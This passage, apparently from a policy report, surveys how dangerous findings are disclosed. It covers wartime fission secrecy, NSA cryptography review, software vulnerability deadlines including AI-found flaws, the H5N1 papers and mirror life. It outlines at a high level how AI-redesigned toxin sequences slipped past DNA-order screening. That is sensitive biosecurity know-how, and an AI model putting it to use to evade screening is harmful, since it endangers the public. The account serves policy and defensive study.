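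Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and gave up on it. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a research institute's summary of a study of Szilard, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may have made little difference, because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons.

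The evidence is compatible with both views. Keeping the figure secret mattered only because the Germans made a mistake that publication might have corrected, and nobody in New York could have counted on that mistake. Secrecy also kept the figure from friends, since the British too still considered carbon an unlikely choice.

In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published a first step towards making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, because they had not noticed that their work had anything to do with fission. A principle of conformity would not have stopped them, since they did not know there was a decision to make. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just begun asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. The editors agreed, which closed this last gap, and within weeks the committee controlled everything published on fission in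 the United States, without any government involvement.

### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

Cryptographers faced a similar request in peacetime. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of a new kind of encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that other governments would adopt codes it could not read. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), NSA director Bobby Inman first sought a law like the one that governs atomic secrets. The proposal had no political support, so he settled for asking researchers to cooperate.

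A study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's lawyer worked out the terms, described in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). Authors would send a manuscript to the agency and a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or follow the agency's advice.

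Researchers had reasons to be wary. In 1977 an NSA employee had warned the organisers of a conference that presenting papers on cryptography might break arms-export law, although Inman said the man had acted on his own. The next year the government, without giving a reason, forbade George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to disclose an encryption device he had invented. It withdrew the order only after a public outcry. When Hellman asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, its staff would not tell him. Davida was the only member of the study group to vote against its plan. He argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one.

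Accounts differ on how well the review worked. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, calls it a failure that researchers had "all but officially ignored". But Wallerstein counted about 46 papers by 1982, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year, so participation was substantial. The agency objected to two of them and settled both cases with the authors. A panel of the computing society ACM (1994) found that the review was still running, with few requests for changes and no lasting harm to research. Inman recalled that it eventually "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

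This does not show that the review prevented any harm. The central ideas were public before it began, and Inman later said that foreign governments had adopted them more slowly than he feared. By 2014 he wished strong encryption had reached companies sooner, because weak commercial security had let thieves take parts of the design of a fighter jet. If Diffie and Hellman had deferred to the most expert institution in their field in 1976, they would probably have delayed something the public needed. Hellman takes little pride in being right. He recalls that he stopped asking what was right and followed his ego. Other scientists who reason that way will sometimes publish something much worse.

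### Secrecy by law

The United States controls information about nuclear weapons design by law rather than relying on consent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, this information is "born secret". According to the reference publisher EBSCO, that means it is classified from the moment someone conceives it. The rule applies even to a private citizen who has never seen a government document.

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It argued that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about the weapons. An editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, according to the encyclopedia article *U.S. v. The Progressive*. Officials offered to rewrite it without the secret material, and the magazine refused. A federal judge then blocked publication. The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb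 Case*, and the government dropped its lawsuit after someone else published the information. The magazine printed the article in November.

The law could stop an identified dissenter, which the cryptography review could not do. But it did not stop other people from working out the same facts, and the trial showed them that it could be done. The law also punished the magazine for showing the government its draft. Cryptographers risked little by showing the NSA their papers because they were free to ignore its answer, whereas an editor who had followed the *Progressive* case would hesitate to send the government a draft.

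### What made silence hold

Withholding a discovery is easier when few people are able to make it. Wallerstein thought the cryptography review suited a field of a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and the NSA worried that newcomers would make a major breakthrough more likely to slip through. But the failure of 1939 involved very few laboratories, so what researchers believe about their competitors can matter as much as how many competitors they have. Breit reduced the number of people who had to agree by relying on a handful of editors, who could hold back any physicist's work submitted to their journals.

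People also have to fear the same outcome. By June 1940 German troops were pursuing the defeated French army, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such censorship six months earlier. The NSA and the cryptographers never agreed to that extent, because the agency wanted to read foreign messages and the researchers wanted businesses and private citizens to be able to send messages that nobody else could read.

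The reviewer has to be competent, trusted, and preferably not a party to the dispute. Breit's committee consisted of physicists judging the work of colleagues. The NSA had the expertise, but it had an interest in the answer and often could not explain its reasons. The appeal panel partly made up for this, since the NSA appointed only a minority of its members.

Finally, scientists need to keep the credit for work they do not publish. Szilard's 1939 plan would have recorded who submitted a result first, and Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Szilard also suggested extra pay for young physicists who had not yet made a name. Credit and extra pay would not have addressed Joliot's worry about funding, and a company racing other AI developers would have a similar worry about its revenue.

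These conditions tended to occur together. The war gave physicists a common enemy and made them more willing to trust a censor, so the history cannot show how well a good reviewer or a promise of credit would have worked without the war.

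## How software vulnerabilities are disclosed

Breit's committee could promise physicists only that their papers would be published eventually, but researchers who find software flaws usually set a date for disclosing them. Researchers and software makers argued for years before settling on this arrangement, and AI models that find thousands of flaws are now straining it.

### How deadlines came about

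Security specialists call it *private disclosure* when the hospital researcher tells only the maker, and *full disclosure* when she publishes everything at once. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* is the compromise, in which she tells the maker first and the public later, usually by a set deadline.

When a researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker, the repair depends on the maker's diligence. The maker pays for the repair, but most of the harm from a break-in falls on others, such as hospitals that use the software and their patients. A maker that expects the researcher to stay silent therefore has little reason to hurry. In the 1990s many makers ignored reports, and some threatened the people who sent them. Researchers responded by publishing flaws on open mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which got the makers' attention but also let criminals learn about the flaws.

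The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, a coordinator since 1988, used to withhold details of a flaw until the vendor had a patch. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch existed. Some people still thought this was too slow, including Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. He told Government Technology that waiting for the vendor helped criminals, who "don't need 45 days", and doubted that CERT/CC could ever satisfy both supporters and opponents of faster disclosure.

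CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the 45-day period. CERT/CC may publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the repair requires changing an established technical standard. Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, made 90 days the best-known deadline. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to makers, allowed 120 days. According to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022), the initiative cut this to between 30 and 90 days for flaws left behind by a faulty patch, because too many makers were releasing patches that didn't work.

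Publishing a flaw does seem to speed up its patch. In 2010 the economist Ashish Arora and three co-authors studied flaws recorded by CERT/CC and by SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that publication made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Suppose a maker has a 1% chance each day of finishing the patch for an unpublished flaw. The patch will take 100 days on average, and 64% of such flaws will still be open after 45 days. At 2.5% a day, the average falls to 40 days and the share still open to 32%.

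The study was observational, so it may exaggerate the effect if finders publish sooner when they know that a patch is nearly ready. It also measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is meant to work through the threat of publication. Project Zero said in January 2020 that makers were fixing, within 90 days, 97.7% of the vulnerabilities it reported, according to Security Magazine. The figure has no comparison group of makers without a deadline, but it is hard to reconcile with makers' indifference in the 1990s.

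### From report to publication

Suppose the hospital researcher chooses coordinated disclosure. She writes to the maker's address for security reports, listing the affected versions and explaining how to reproduce the flaw and what an intruder could do with it. She also states her deadline, as Google Project Zero (2019) does in every first report.

After a researcher reports a flaw, the software's maker has to reproduce and confirm it and work out which of its products share the faulty code. If the maker doesn't reply, the researcher can warn it that she will publish, or she can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack time. If they accept, they try to reach the maker themselves and plan to publish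 45 days after their first attempt, unless they negotiate another date.

Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret while the maker writes and tests a patch. This embargo ends when the maker releases the patch with an *advisory*, a notice that lists the affected versions and the steps customers should take. The maker or the coordinator also files a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, which gives the flaw a number so that a hospital and its suppliers, for example, can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

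Technical details often come last. Other researchers need them to check the repair and learn from the mistake, but the details also help attackers break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch. Project Zero has more than once changed when it publishes them. In 2020 it published on day 90, however early the patch had come. In 2021 it moved to a "90+30" rule, which Willis (2021) explained as giving users 30 days to install the patch. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the details of a flaw patched on day 47 came out on day 77, and those of a flaw patched on day 83 came out on day 113. If the maker had no patch by day 90, Project Zero published the flaw that day, unless the maker had asked for a grace period and could finish within 14 more days. For flaws that attackers were already using, the limit was 7 days, with a possible 3 days' grace.

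In July 2025 Project Zero added a step to the start of its disclosure process (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would announce that it had done so, naming the maker, the product and the deadline but giving no technical detail. This mainly helps companies that build someone else's code into their own products and might otherwise hear of a flaw only when the patch appears. In early November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) listed a report sent to Apple on 30 October about "macOS Frameworks", with a deadline of 28 January. Attackers learn very little from such an entry, since they already assume that macOS has flaws.

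### Embargoes with many members

A flaw in a design that many makers share is harder to keep secret. The makers all need to have their patches ready on the same day, because attackers can use the first patch to find the flaw in the other products. Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of processor design flaws, are the best-known case. Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. A 90-day deadline would have expired at the end of August, but the repair involved processors, operating systems, browsers and cloud services, so the companies agreed to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018.

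The embargo ended six days early. Programmers develop Linux in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing in a large change with little explanation. Journalists worked out roughly what the change was for, and the companies published on 3 January, seven months after the first report. Some smaller operating-system projects had received late warning or none. Intel later told Congress that it had not warned the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke.

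Each company added to an embargo makes a leak more likely, by the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If 50 companies each have an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. But companies left out of the embargo, which tend to be small, will have unprotected customers on the day the vulnerability is published.

Anthropic ran into the same problem in 2026 when it gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The project's confidentiality terms kept the 50 or so member organisations from warning others about what they found. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic loosened the terms in May after critics, including the congressman Josh Gottheimer, argued that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks.

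### Governments as finders, and a duty to report

Intelligence agencies also look for flaws, and they may want to use what they find. The US government decides whether to tell the maker about a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that discovers a flaw not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies with an interest. A board of their representatives weighs how widely Americans use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how useful it is for spying or police work. The board votes if it cannot agree, and it reconsiders each withheld flaw every year. The process has a sizeable gap, because flaws that reach the government under a confidentiality agreement with a foreign or private partner can escape it.

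In 2015 the NSA said that it disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it had put through its own review, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them. When an agency keeps a flaw secret, others can also obtain it and use it in attacks. The NSA used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for several years before unknown intruders obtained the agency's tools and published them in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. In May, criminals used the flaw to spread the WannaCry program, which locked computers in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

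The case for stockpiling a flaw depends heavily on how likely others are to find it. At the 5.7% annual rate from the review by Lbath and colleagues, a flaw kept secret for five years has about a 25% chance of being rediscovered. If AI models raise that rate, stockpiling becomes harder to defend.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of products with digital elements sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. A maker must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national emergency response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also tell affected users. From December 2027, makers will also need to have a policy on coordinated disclosure and repair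 flaws without delay.

The reporting duty covers only flaws that someone is known to be exploiting, so it does not affect most coordinated disclosure. Security specialists objected in 2023 that it would still give governments a collection of unrepaired flaws, which intruders could steal and intelligence agencies might be tempted to use. Legislators responded by letting the national teams delay forwarding a report when there are security reasons to do so. This limits how widely the flaws are shared but does not remove the temptation to use them.

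### When AI models find the flaws

Coordinated disclosure developed among people who might need weeks to find one serious flaw. The largest public record of AI models doing this work is a dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) counts the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, its counts were as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
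| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who look after open-source software) had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. In late spring, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gave the dashboard's count as 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%. The proportion then doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of these flaws were reported recently, so maintainers have had little time to deal with them, and others are probably not worth fixing.

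Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, is much less impressed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn. Anthropic names a finding in the ledger only when its disclosure window closes, which may partly explain why its own count of 629 is higher. Even by that count, fixes are falling far behind discoveries.

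The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool curl, received 45 of them. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. But penetration testers who assessed 97 findings from an early version of Anthropic's free scanning service found only one invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Another 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes encryption software, said AI reports had been "appalling" 18 months earlier, but he thought Anthropic's were now as good as people's, and sometimes better.

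These results are compatible, because the testers looked only at findings rated high or critical across 48 projects, while Stenberg looked at everything sent to one project that many people had already searched. Anthropic's own rate of 94% confirmed findings includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it is a better measure of how often the models are right about the code than of how often a report is useful.

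AI companies differ on who checks each report. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review every flaw found by an automated system before the company reports it. Anthropic used to do the same, but review became its bottleneck. Its scanning service now sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who opt in, and is intended for teams that can already keep up with their serious reports. Some maintainers do want every finding. While Anthropic was validating its first flaw in Mozilla's Firefox browser, Claude found fifty more ways to crash the program, and Mozilla asked for all the findings in bulk.

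Some recipients of vulnerability reports are struggling to handle the volume. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on a security mailing list, the maintainer Jeremy Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the code of its open-source projects under one of its reward programmes from 1 October 2026, because most of the automated reports were invalid, according to *Google zastavil program odměn za nalezení chyb v open-source projektech* (2026), an article on the Czech news site Root.cz.

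### The argument over 90 days

A long embargo makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw before it ends. The security analyst Himanshu Anand argues that this no longer holds. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, he recalls reporting a serious flaw in an online shop and learning that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. He asked how many others had found it and kept quiet. The same article describes a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw in spring 2026 that collapsed within hours, before any version of Linux had a patch ready, because other people had independently found and published the same kind of flaw.

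Anand picked these cases to make his point. Google's *Expanding Transparency* gives a broader figure, saying that Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Some of that increase must come from people sending more reports overall, so it does not measure the rate of rediscovery. It does suggest that many people with similar tools are finding the same things.

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened their disclosure deadlines for this reason. Project Zero abandoned 90+30 and will publish a flaw a set number of days after reporting it. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the schedule. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lists the company's new terms, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious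 Bugs* (2026) compares them with the old ones.

| Finder | Deadline | If attackers are using the flaw | Full detail after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | May publish sooner | No separate wait |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days, under Google's general policy | On the original deadline |
| Anthropic, reports made in 2026 | 90 days | 7 days | 45 days later |
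| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity; 45 for the rest | 7 days | 30 days later |
| OpenAI (2025 policy) | None | May publish without consent | No fixed period |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to delay publishing a flaw's details once a patch exists. Project Zero thinks attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once, so waiting a month gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits, to give users time to install the patch. Project Zero's premise is reasonable for skilled attackers with good models, but the wait may still slow down others. Oddly, Project Zero's new rule can give users more time to install an early patch. If a patch were ready on day 10, the details would be published on day 40 under the old rule but on day 90 under the present one. This advantage will shrink as the 90-day deadline gets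 shorter.

Anthropic and Project Zero also differ over severity. Anthropic gives makers less time to fix worse flaws because those could do more damage. Project Zero objects that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Both points are true, but the expected harm from waiting depends on both likelihood and damage. This favours Anthropic's approach, as long as the finder and the maker can agree on severity without a long dispute.

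OpenAI, by contrast, commits to no timetable for disclosing vulnerabilities. It usually publishes only with the maker's consent, but reserves the right to publish without it if the maker is unresponsive or has not acted diligently. This spares overworked volunteer maintainers, but it also removes the pressure that deadlines were meant to put on makers.

When Project Zero consulted software makers, they objected that a sudden change would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers and push makers to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others. They also said that a maker with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw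 her team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except one that took 31.

Her figure shows that volunteers can meet a 30-day deadline when the reports are well checked. It is weak evidence about what happens when thousands of reports arrive from several companies at once, and Anthropic's record of 629 patches looks very different. Project Zero also phased in its change over more than a year, which partly answers the makers' first objection.

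How much a shorter deadline helps depends on the rate of rediscovery. At 5.7% a year, somebody else has a 1.4% chance of finding a given flaw within 90 days and a 0.5% chance within 30, so shortening the deadline would hardly matter. At 50% a year, the chances would be about 16% and 5.5%, a difference of roughly ten percentage points. But a 30-day deadline also reveals any flaw still unpatched on day 30 to every attacker. At the 50% rate, the shorter deadline would do more harm than good if more than roughly one flaw in ten became public unpatched on day 30 but would have been patched by day 90. The true limit is probably lower, because many of the people who rediscover a flaw are honest. The dispute largely depends on the current rate, and nobody has published a good estimate of it.

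Stanley was tempted to go further and drop embargoes for flaws found by a language model, on the assumption that anyone else could easily find them too. This may be sensible for an easy flaw in a small program, since the maintainers can discuss the repair openly and finish it sooner. But it would be reckless for a flaw like Spectre, which took many companies months to repair.

A deadline also has to be kept to have any effect. About three weeks after Anthropic launched its dashboard, VulnCheck counted ten findings still unpublished after the 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws already past the limit. The extension was considerate to volunteers, but software makers who see deadlines slip will take the next one less seriously.

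Anthropic's new deadlines also don't cover a large part of what its models find. They don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports on the dashboard went directly to maintainers without an outside firm's check. A deadline also doesn't begin until someone sends a report. Outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had reported through them. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says it hasn't yet reported many real flaws because it lacks the capacity. The ledger records some of these as coded fingerprints, which will let Anthropic prove later what it knew and when, but the makers can't begin repairs until it sends the reports. Deadlines developed to press slow makers to fix flaws, and no comparable norm yet limits how long a finder may hold a flaw before telling anyone.

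## How the life sciences handle dangerous results

Disclosure deadlines work in software because the maker can write a patch and send it to every customer. A virologist who learns how a virus could get past the immune system has no maker to notify and no fix that can be sent to everyone. The closest equivalent to a patch is a vaccine, which takes a long time to develop and distribute. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines that December, far faster than ever before. It took until late 2021 for half the world's population to receive a dose.

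Publication also does more lasting damage in biology than in software. An exploit stops working against people once they install a patch, but instructions for making a virus remain useful for as long as people lack immunity, and nobody can recall the copies that readers have saved. Biologists have therefore relied less on disclosure deadlines than on deciding which experiments to do and who may see the details.

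### From Asilomar to mousepox

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous, and to keep postponing the riskiest ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their conclusions into safety guidelines in 1976. Those guidelines are still in force, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards.

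Asilomar shows that scientists can voluntarily pause promising research, at least in a young field where they all fear the same accident. But the organisers left deliberate misuse off the agenda. The participants were deciding how to do experiments safely and did not consider keeping the results secret.

The mousepox paper of 2001 raised the question of whether to publish dangerous results, which Asilomar had left out. The Australian team had been trying to make a contraceptive to control mouse plagues, and had no reason to expect a virus that killed vaccinated animals. The experiment was over before anyone asked whether publishing was wise. Partly in response, a committee of the National Academies listed seven kinds of experiment in 2004 that deserved review before they began, and the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In *New USG policy for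 stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) observes that most of the list reappears in the seven outcomes that define dangerous research under current American policy.

### The H5N1 papers

By 2011 doctors had confirmed several hundred human infections with H5N1, a bird influenza, and more than half of those patients had died. The virus rarely passed from one person to another, and scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread easily among people. Two teams with NIH funding produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, mammals that flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka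 sent his to *Nature*.

The NSABB reviewed both papers that autumn and recommended in December that the journals publish them without the details that would let someone reproduce the viruses. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board reasoned that health officials needed to know H5N1 could cause a pandemic, and that it could tell them this without making the methods public. The board had no power to enforce its advice, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre in Minnesota.

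Scientists who monitored H5N1 in the countries where it circulated had a good claim to the redacted details, but no one had a secure and lawful way to send the details only to them. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments so that governments and scientists could discuss what to do. The pause lasted about a year. In February 2012 a panel convened by the World Health Organization favoured full publication, as MDedge reported.

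The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Its members read revised manuscripts, questioned both authors, saw unpublished field data on the virus and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's once he had clarified several scientific points.

The members disagreed first about how dangerous Fouchier's viruses were. The majority concluded that none of the mutations in either paper appeared to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and that nobody could therefore use the information to cause harm soon. To the minority, Fouchier's altered viruses appeared as dangerous as the natural strain they came from, and they thought his paper would help an attacker immediately. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because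 he had worked with less virulent strains.

They also disagreed about the benefits of publishing. The majority thought that knowing the mutations could help health agencies monitor birds and people for dangerous strains and decide which vaccines to stockpile. They also feared that if the mutations were withheld, other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information and would share less of their own. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, in which case the published mutations would distract the people monitoring it. The minority also argued that even if the virus did acquire those mutations, surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

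That last objection is strong, but redaction was unlikely to achieve much by then, because Fouchier had already presented the work and editors, reviewers and colleagues had seen the drafts. The majority did not reject redaction in principle, since they advised Fouchier to leave out anything that would let a reader build a virus both lethal and airborne. They concluded that the revised paper contained no such information.

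On 20 April the NIH director, Francis Collins, announced that the government agreed, as The Scientist reported. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export permit before sending his manuscript abroad. CIDRAP (2012) reported that he planned to submit it without one, but he eventually applied under protest and received the permit. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about half a year after the board asked for redaction.

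The dispute led to rules that applied earlier in the research. The day before the board announced its votes, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to assess proposals involving listed dangerous pathogens. According to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, agencies could require changes to an experiment and decide how and to whom researchers would communicate the results. In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in 2017, when it assigned a health department panel to review such proposals.

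Critics say this review barely functioned. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, writes that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments, allowed almost all of them, and never saw NIH-funded work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan. The panel may have reviewed so few because few proposals met the definition, but the funding agencies decided which proposals to refer, and outsiders had little way to check those decisions.

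### Holding back until a defence exists

In 2013, a Californian team withheld the genetic sequence of a botulinum toxin it had identified, and said it would publish the sequence once there was an effective antitoxin. The H5N1 redaction had no such clear condition for release. But the team's embargo also denied the sequence to most of the laboratories that could have helped develop the antitoxin. An embargo that lasts until a defence is ready has to give access to the people who can build that defence.

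Scientists at Microsoft managed this ten years later, when they found a weakness in the software that DNA companies use to screen orders for genes resembling those of known threats. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign toxic proteins, changing their sequences while keeping their predicted structure. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) reports that the redesigned sequences passed undetected through the filters of two large suppliers.

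Horvitz took a draft paper to a workshop on AI safety in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then in charge of biosecurity at the National Security Council, advised him not to distribute it, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Horvitz's group instead adopted the procedure used for unpatched software flaws. *When AI Meets Biology* (Horvitz, 2025) describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, in which they wrote patches for the screening software and distributed them worldwide. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported the weakness in the software and the repair together. It came out about two years after the workshop, far later than Project Zero's 90-day deadline would have allowed.

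The team generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins to test the screening. The patches greatly improved detection, especially of the variants most likely to work like the original toxin, but a small fraction still got through. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall points out that the team made none of the proteins in a laboratory. Doing so might have broken the treaties against biological weapons. The results therefore show what the filters missed, but it is still unknown how many of the variants would poison anyone.

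James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, a co-author of the paper, is somewhat reassured by how rarely anyone seems to attempt misuse. His company has referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. The low count suggests that clumsy attempts are rare, but it would not include an order disguised well enough to pass the screening.

Before publishing, the group consulted government agencies and biosecurity specialists, who disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce and build on the work, and others wanted to minimise the risk. The group settled on *tiered access*. Anyone can read the paper, but a non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the sensitive data and code, sorted by how much harm they could do. A researcher who wants them gives her name, institution and purpose.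 A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and if it approves, she signs an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The rules provide for releasing material once the risk has fallen, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the arrangement indefinitely.

Horvitz believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed such a scheme. The NSABB said in 2012 that there was a critical need for something like it, so biology took thirteen years to produce a working example. This case was also easy, because the weakness lay in software and a modest number of companies could install the repair. IBBIS could store the full H5N1 papers just as securely, but people would still need a vaccine against the virus.

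### Warning about mirror life before anyone can make it

In every known organism, proteins consist of "left-handed" building blocks and DNA of "right-handed" ones. A *mirror bacterium* would have the opposite handedness throughout. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that most of its natural predators could not attack it. In the worst case, it could spread through the world's ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. Some of the 38 authors had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day, and most were initially sceptical of the danger.

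"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life," a 2024 paper in *Science*, estimates that the ability to create mirror bacteria is at least a decade away and mainly proposes that nobody create them. It asks funders not to fund research with that goal and governments to consider controls on a few of the necessary components. It proposes no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs. It considers physical containment and built-in weaknesses as alternatives, but laboratories have accidents, and somebody could later remove the weaknesses.

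The case for openness was much stronger for mirror life than for H5N1, even though publishing a description of a possible catastrophe risks drawing attackers' attention to it. No attacker could use the warning soon, because creating mirror life needs large investments and major technical advances. The people most likely to create it first were ordinary scientists with public grants, and they could not avoid a danger they had not heard of. The essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues that humanity can avoid the threat only if knowledge of it is widespread.

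Funders do not always act on early warnings. Ireland (2026) notes in *Danger in the mirror* that scientists warned of the dangers of mirror life in *Science* in 1992, yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. The 2024 warning had more effect. Several American funders have said they will not support creating mirror life, and a UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. Participants at a 2025 meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe.

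Scientists disagree about how far short of a living mirror cell research should stop. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would prefer that nobody built a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Others want one because it would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture. The evidence about the risk is also incomplete. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the bacteria would escape the immune system. Fady wants laboratories to test this, which they can do without taking any step towards a mirror organism.

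### The American rules at the end of 2026

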